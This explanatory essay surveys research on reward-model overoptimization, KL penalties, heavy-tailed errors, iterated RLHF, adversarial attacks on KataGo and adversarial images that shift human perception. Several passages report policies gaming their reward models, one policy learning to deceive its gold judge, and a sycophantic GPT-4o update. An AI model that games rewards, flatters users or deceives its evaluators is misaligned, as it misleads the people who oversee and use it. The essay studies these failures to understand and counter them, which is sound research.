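Drug researchers use offline optimization programs to design molecules that a learned predictor scores as active against a biological target. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested whether such programs exploit their predictor. They divided a set of molecules with known activity into two halves and trained three predictors of the same kind:

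- **The optimized predictor** learned from the first half, and its score guided the search.
- **The model control** learned from the same half but with different random choices during training.
- **The data control** learned from the second half.

The optimized predictor and the two controls should be about equally accurate. If a designed molecule is really active, all three should tend to score it highly. If its high score comes from a quirk of the optimized predictor, the controls should score it lower.

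Renz and colleagues ran three search methods on three biological targets. The optimized score rose steadily, while the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. They concluded that the searches exploited features specific to one predictor or to its training data, and suggested ending a search when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that this conclusion depends on an untested assumption, because the predictors may already have disagreed about ordinary molecules with high scores. To check, they set aside a tenth of the molecules before training any predictor, added close chemical variants of them to get smoother estimates, and compared the scores.

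The optimized predictor's scores already differed from the data control's on ordinary molecules. For one target, those that the optimized predictor rated highest scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on that predictor but less than 0.2 on the data control. Across the three targets, the average difference reached about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. A search that only found more molecules like these would also produce a large gap.

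Their argument amounts to splitting the gap in two. Let s be the optimized score of a designed molecule, k its control score, and c(s) the average control score of ordinary molecules that also have the optimized score s. Then

s − k = [s − c(s)] + [c(s) − k].

The first bracket is predictor error, because ordinary molecules with the same score show the same disagreement. The second bracket is the disagreement added by the search. Suppose ordinary molecules with a score of 0.55 average 0.15 on the control. If designed molecules with that score also average 0.15, the whole gap of 0.40 is predictor error. If they average 0.05, the gap is 0.50, and the search added 0.10 of it.

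Langevin and colleagues used ordinary molecules to calculate the range of control scores to expect at each stage of the search. The actual control scores didn't fall below that range, so predictor error alone could explain the results. They then set up two tasks in which the predictors agreed much better on ordinary molecules, and the optimized and control scores no longer diverged.

The two kinds of error need different tests. A developer can detect plain predictor error without any search by checking high-scoring held-out examples separately from the rest. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this error when such examples are rare, and in these datasets, which had 667 to 842 molecules each, only 40 to 140 were active. Errors that occur only in molecules found by a search won't show up in any sample of ordinary molecules, no matter how the developer sorts it.

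Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out exploitation. The searches tended to produce molecules that were unstable, impossible to make or full of very unusual fragments, and the control models may have mis-scored these too. Two predictors can both give a high score to an inactive molecule. The comparison also needs ordinary molecules that score as highly as the designed ones, and a strong enough search will find molecules that score higher than any ordinary one.

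Zhang and colleagues' gibberish meets a similar test for exploitation. The text is clearly worthless even without a second predictor, and both random tokens and unoptimized scrambled text scored far lower on average. The reasoning policy whose scores dropped after rewording also meets the test, though a little less clearly, since rewording had almost no effect on ordinary solutions. The GPT-4o update looks more like plain predictor error. If users already tended to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, OpenAI could have found the problem before training on the ratings by checking a sample of highly rated answers for flattery.

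## Can limited optimization and fresh labels keep a proxy safe?

Zhang and colleagues found their high-scoring gibberish with an unconstrained search. Developers who train chatbots usually optimize less strongly. They accept that the reward model has bad errors somewhere, and hope the policy won't reach them if it stays close to its starting point, or if people label its new answers before it moves further.

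### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, developers train the policy to maximize

(average score of its answers) − λ · KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π, π₀) is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the answers x that the new policy gives. An answer that has become 100 times as likely contributes ln 100, or about 4.6.

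*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that programs usually apply this penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end of the answer. If a policy raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and then produces it, the penalty for that token is λ·ln 5, or about 1.6λ.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but training still optimizes the same faulty score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection and recommends correcting the score instead. It also notes that some recent large training runs for reasoning succeeded without a KL penalty. At least one of those runs assigned rewards by fixed rules, so it had no learned reward model to exploit.

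### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring how much optimization a proxy can withstand requires many judgements of true value, which are expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true value. They had it choose the better answer in each pair, then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those choices. Finally, they optimized against the proxies with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning.

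With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 returned an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Gold scores on single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

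Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β·ln d).

Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

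The paper shows its coefficients only in graphs, so suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is α²/(4β) = 1. A d of 2 means a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 147. The gain then falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000, 0.66 at n = 60,000, and zero at about n = 24 million. If β were half as large, the peak gain would double and would come at about n = 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·d.

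Larger reward models gave higher peaks. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. With reinforcement learning, the same α fit reward models of every size, while β fell as they grew.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced its later fall, but the coefficients followed no clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss do equally well under best-of-1,000, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. If so, average error partly predicts robustness, at least among similar models trained on the same kind of data.

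Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty helped no more than stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method may be wrong for the other.

### What later experiments found

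Newer models show the same rise and fall. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores. When the trained judges scored answers without reasoning first, every policy trained against them eventually got worse according to the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the decline and led to higher peak scores, but adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the decline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports the same pattern in counselling and creative writing, using separate benchmarks to measure quality.

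Liu and colleagues read the answers of policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring, and found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. The gold score had kept rising, which made it look as if these judges had solved the problem. A gold model can stand in for people only while the policy is too weak to fool it, and a gold score that never falls may mean that the policy has become strong enough to do so.

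In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied story writing with a gold judge of 32 billion parameters. Larger judges again produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to policy quality, since a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

They also tried five penalty strengths. The weakest produced the best policy, with a peak gold rating of 1,122 on a chess-style scale, compared with 357 for the strongest. This may not be evidence against restraint, because those runs were short and, by the paper's rough estimates, the policies hadn't moved far, so they may not have reached the point where the gold score falls. The gold ratings may also be unreliable. In another run, 94% of the policy's outputs at its highest-rated point began with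 the same line, and a different judge found no clear difference between policies that the gold judge had rated differently.

How strong the penalty should be depends partly on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model,

gain in true value ≤ σ·√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the ceiling, and the ceiling rises very slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%.

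Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The simple bound on best-of-n gives the same scaling.

The simplified model assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but a real reward model is useful only because it generalizes. The formula still fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very well, although for the smallest proxies a formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well. The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not policy training.

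Developers can also change the penalty during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradually weakening the penalty works better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing π₀ with the latest policy works better still. The paper attributes the second improvement to keeping the policy near answers that the reward model scores reliably.

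### Rare answers with enormous scores

Whether a KL penalty can work in principle depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls errors heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, such as e^(−t) or e^(−t/100). Errors that follow a bell curve are light-tailed.

Suppose ordinary answers score about 0, but worthless answers with a score of t exist for every large t. A policy can give a worthless answer with score t in a fraction 1/t of cases and otherwise behave as before. This raises its average score by about 1, whatever t is. Its KL divergence from the original policy depends on how rarely the original policy gave those worthless answers.

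| Score of the worthless answer (t) | How often the policy gives it | KL cost, original probability 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost, original probability e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With λ = 2, the light-tailed policy incurs a penalty of between 1.3 and 2 for a gain of 1, so the change isn't worthwhile. The heavy-tailed policy's penalty is 0.73 in the first row and under 0.03 in the last. Raising λ doesn't help, because a large enough t makes this penalty arbitrarily small. The gain can also be larger than 1. If one in 10,000 of the policy's answers scores a million, its average score rises by 100 with a KL divergence of about 0.003.

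Such a policy scores very highly but is no better than the original, because people almost always see the answers they would have seen anyway. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, but not that training would find one. Capping the score prevents the problem but can introduce other errors. For example, an agent that trades shares needs to take enormous losses seriously.

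If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty can reach any level of true value as λ shrinks. The penalty is enough here because a very high score is always partly due to real quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*) also prove that the tail of the error determines whether heavy optimization helps, is useless or does harm.

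Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens and the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by a chatbot both looked like bell curves. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for the chatbot's ordinary text. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write that string that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL and raise the average score by only 0.02. A policy could raise its average score far more, for the same KL, by favoring ordinary high-scoring answers.

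The scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Kwa and colleagues still didn't conclude that the KL penalty makes training safe, because they think the errors probably depend on the true value. If so, the reassuring theorem doesn't apply, and something besides the penalty must help explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. They also say a stronger search might find heavier tails.

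Errors that depend on the true value can produce a decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured, even when large errors are very rare. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but its scores for middling answers, worth between −1 and 1, have random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The average true value is about 0.74 among answers that score at least 1, 0.57 among those that score at least 2, and 0.32 among those that score at least 4. In that last group, middling answers whose scores were raised by error outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to one.

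### Labelling the answers the policy has moved to

All these limits concern a reward model that stays fixed while the policy moves away from the data. Developers can instead pause optimization periodically, ask people to compare the policy's latest answers, and retrain the reward model.

A reader of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that limited optimization with fresh labels removes most of the need for robust reward models, because the reward model only has to be right, on average, about the answers the current policy gives. Each round of feedback then allows a little more optimization. A less robust reward model would need more rounds, which would raise the cost of labeling, though larger models seem to need fewer labels.

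Suppose that no round of optimization makes any answer more than ten times as likely. After six rounds, some answers could be a million times as likely as they were at the start. But if the reward model is retrained after each round and has a small average error on the new policy's answers, the next round can multiply that error by at most ten.

Gleave agreed that faults in the reward model don't matter if the policy never encounters them, because the policy is the finished product. But he worried that the number of labels could grow exponentially if people had to correct most of the errors one by one. In that case, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people reward the policy directly. He also saw no reason why the accidental adversarial training during human feedback should work better than explicit adversarial training, which had left models vulnerable.

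The reader answered that training on human feedback was already popular commercially, so the labels evidently weren't too expensive. Gleave thought this might change, because today's training mostly brings out abilities that a language model already has, which takes few steps. Teaching a model to do something much better than any person would take many more steps, and he didn't expect people to supply labels fast enough for that.

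Gao and colleagues had worked out what their formula implies for repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, then

gain in gold score = d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k).

For a fixed total distance, going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen. But in the most optimistic case for limited optimization and fresh labels, the policy moves as far as is useful in each of k rounds, which makes the peak k times as far out and k times as high.

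Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of training. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied fresh labels for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances, and the proxy's scores were much closer to the gold model's. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained under every variant, so the coefficients don't stay the same as rounds continue. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and larger models might keep improving for longer.

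The best variant kept all the old labels and restarted the policy from its original state in every round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, partly because its answers had become less varied. In the same exchange, Gleave had suggested a method close to the best variant: train the policy, collect feedback on it, roll it back to the last checkpoint, and train it again with the corrected reward model. He expected this to take more labels, and thought the number of extra labels would be a good measure of how much the lack of robustness matters.

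None of this helps if the people who supply the labels are fooled. The reader accepted that labelers would have to withstand whatever the policy learned to show them, but considered that a different problem. Wolf and colleagues couldn't test whether labelers would be fooled, because their labels came from the same gold model that defined the true value.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Repeated labelling corrects an error only after the policy has made it. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so people care only about average behaviour over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can do irreversible harm.

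Suppose each bad answer does 1 unit of harm, and developers need to see 1,000 of them before they notice a fault and fix it. A system with 50 such faults does 50,000 units of harm over its lifetime, which is tolerable if it makes ten million decisions that each do about 1 unit of good. If one bad decision can do ten million units of harm, fixing the fault afterwards is no use. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, and the harm to most users was probably small, but a company couldn't reverse a decision that had released a dangerous pathogen.

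The stakes also change what Kwa and colleagues' result means. A policy that gives an absurdly overrated answer once in 10,000 times is merely useless when the stakes are low, but when they are high, that one answer could be disastrous. It would also barely increase the KL penalty.

The reader who debated with Gleave suggested that, when the stakes are high, a reward model could be used as a filter that blocks terrible outputs before they take effect. The filter could be wrong about many things, as long as it never gave a terrible output a decent score. Average accuracy and frequent relabelling don't meet this worst-case requirement.

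The two also disagreed about whether exploiting a reward model during training is dangerous. The reader expected it only to make the system somewhat less useful. Even a weak model could do it, the reader argued, so it should appear early, when companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Gleave mainly worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could strengthen some part of the system that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might teach it to hide better, in which case errors made in low-stakes training could survive into high-stakes use.

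## Does greater ability bring robustness?

Image classifiers and reward models make many ordinary mistakes, so their exploitable points might disappear once they become good enough at their tasks. The board game Go can be used to test this, because the best programs already play far better than any person. Go should also favour robustness. The programs learn by playing against themselves, so they always face an opponent that is trying to win, and the rules decide the winner, so the training data contain no wrong labels.

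### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. More search makes it stronger. They estimated that it already plays better than any person when it searches 128 positions per move.

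They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. To choose a move, it looks ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It has no access to the network's parameters.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
4. When it wins often enough, the researchers give it a harder opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

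The researchers' first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A Go player may pass instead of moving, and the game ends when both players pass. The adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary lost every game after that, so the researchers trained another.

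The new adversary used just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. It found a different weakness, which worked even without the added rule:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search improves robustness, but very slowly. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. In five positions from games it had lost, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

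The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's ranking. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific fault in KataGo.

### Stones in a ring

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling every empty point next to it. Players therefore have to track how many empty points each group has left.

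The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a large ring of stones, which the adversary then gradually surrounds from outside. For a long time KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find. But KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

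David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points. The network can count a group's empty points by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding the empty points beside each one. This works for a line of stones, even one with branches. In a ring, the total comes back to where it started and the network counts the same points again, so the ring appears much safer than it is. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. In his test positions, KataGo's misjudgement went away when he broke the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded.

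A correct count would need a more complicated method. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so learning that method would barely have improved KataGo's average results. Self-play didn't supply the missing examples, because KataGo played against a copy of itself, which also misjudged rings and so had no reason to steer the game towards one.

Other programs have the same fault. Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, while a beginner should win none. An experienced player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the research, thought the rates were low because the adversary had memorized KataGo's habits. The other programs misjudged the same final positions but sometimes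 happened to play moves that spoiled the trap.

People can use the trap more flexibly. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked version of KataGo on a public server. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

### Attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had begun using in December 2022, was to start a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings on the board. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can combine information from distant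 parts of the board in a single layer. If Wu's explanation was complete, this program should have been much harder to trap.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
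| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones and then couldn't capture back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. Training that adversary took only 6% as much compute as training its target. Against KataGo after nine rounds, the last adversary in the series used 26% as much training compute as KataGo, and the separately trained one used less than 5%.

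The defences made attacks harder. The original adversary had won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, while the separately trained one won 4% at that level. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own account of these experiments, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version also fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. But each defence had stopped the original attack almost completely, so testing against that attack alone would have been as misleading as the one-step test of image classifiers.

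The vision transformer result suggests that Wu's explanation is at most partial. Even the original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of their games when the transformer searched 512 positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays itself may never explore some kinds of position. They also found that KataGo seemed to learn each variety of ring separately, although to a person the varieties differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

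The Go results offer some support for Christiano's view as well. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. With a faster way to find attacks, developers might be able to train KataGo on enough varieties of ring for it to learn the general idea.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tried a network that alternates between the two designs. On 24 games from the original adversary, it reduced the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but earlier defences had also stopped this attack, so the result is a poor guide to what a newly trained adversary could do.

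In Scientific American, Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". This is good evidence that great ability doesn't by itself make a system robust. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker evidence about other systems, because Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Training methods developed for games such as poker might do better, because they aim directly at strategies that no opponent can exploit.

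### Changing what people see

Beginners can learn to avoid the ring trap from a short explanation. People are also the usual example of a robust system in vision, because the tiny changes that fool an ordinary image classifier hardly affect them. But those changes were found by searching for the classifier's errors, so people's resistance to them doesn't show how people would do against a search for their own errors.

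Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's judgement, so Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained classifiers as a substitute. They searched for changes to photographs that altered a classifier's answer, then showed the changed photographs to people for a fifth of a second. The viewers chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

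They measured a change by its total size across the 150,528 numbers that make up an image. On this scale, two typical photographs are about 130 apart and the greatest possible distance is 388. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random changes of up to 30 don't affect which object people see. At size 30, they found:

- When the search aimed only to change the classifier's answer, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.
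- When the search aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time. Guessing would give 11%.
- Changes found with an ordinary classifier had very little effect on people.
- Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, up to the same total size, didn't make people choose it more often.

The effect was about the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. People were still more robust than the classifiers, since disrupting their answers to the same degree typically took a change about twice as large.

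A change of 30 is small compared with the distance between photographs, but it is about five times the largest total change allowed by the usual limit for ImageNet attacks, which is 4 on a scale of 255 for each pixel. It is also ten times the size of the changes that the most effective classifier was trained against. Many of the altered pictures contain visible features of the new category, so a viewer who answers "bird" may be describing the picture correctly.

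Smaller changes have smaller effects. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of one picture, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy that the networks rated as more catlike only a few percentage points more often than chance, but they did so reliably, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a 255-point scale. In one experiment, the other copy contained the same change flipped left to right, which shows that the effect depended on how the change fitted the picture.

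*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that standard-sized attacks on a robust classifier, which change each pixel by up to 8, occasionally also change what people see. Most viewers mistook one altered picture of a house for a road.

People and networks can agree on adversarial images without sharing a weakness. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examines images that had fooled ordinary networks and finds that people's agreement with the networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. Much of the earlier agreement seemed to come from people making educated guesses based on features such as colour.

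### When people supply the labels

Gaziv and colleagues' results may mean that adversarial training makes models respond to the same features as people, and so makes their weaknesses more similar. This would explain why changes found with ordinary classifiers had so little effect on viewers. If the altered picture really does show a bird, this similarity would help developers, because people would label the picture correctly and the model would give the same label. But if people and the model make the same mistake, new human labels will contain that mistake, and the model's answer will pass a test against human judgement.

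So far the resemblance is only partial. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust classifiers on strange pictures, and those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more often. Human labels could therefore still correct many of the models' errors.

The other reading is that a good enough search can exploit people too. Gaziv and colleagues searched with an imperfect model of human vision, so they regard their results as a lower limit on how easily small changes to an image can mislead people. A policy whose reward depends on people's ratings could have a better guide, because the ratings themselves show which answers win approval, whether or not the answers are good. More labels from the same people would then reinforce bad answers that win approval, as with flattery.

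As with separately trained reward models, asking several people to judge each answer helps only if they have different weaknesses. If an answer fools each of five labellers 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the same answers fool all five, the majority will be wrong as often as a single labeller. Gaziv and colleagues didn't tailor their pictures to individual viewers, so the weaknesses they found must be largely shared. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that each person also has their own weaknesses, which would be hard to find because it is difficult to run such a search on one person.

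Brief glances at photographs are also a poor model of careful labelling. A labeller can reread an answer, check its facts or ask for help, and the experiments didn't test whether the large effects persist when people check this carefully. But extra time won't help when a plan is too complicated for anyone to judge.

In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave pointed out that fresh labels stop helping when people can't judge an answer, because they can't supply a correction. The best response he could see was to train the reward model to output "I don't know" on such inputs and leave them to a method in which AI helps people judge. He thought recognizing a suspicious input might be a fair bit easier than always scoring it correctly, but that researchers were still far from doing it reliably.
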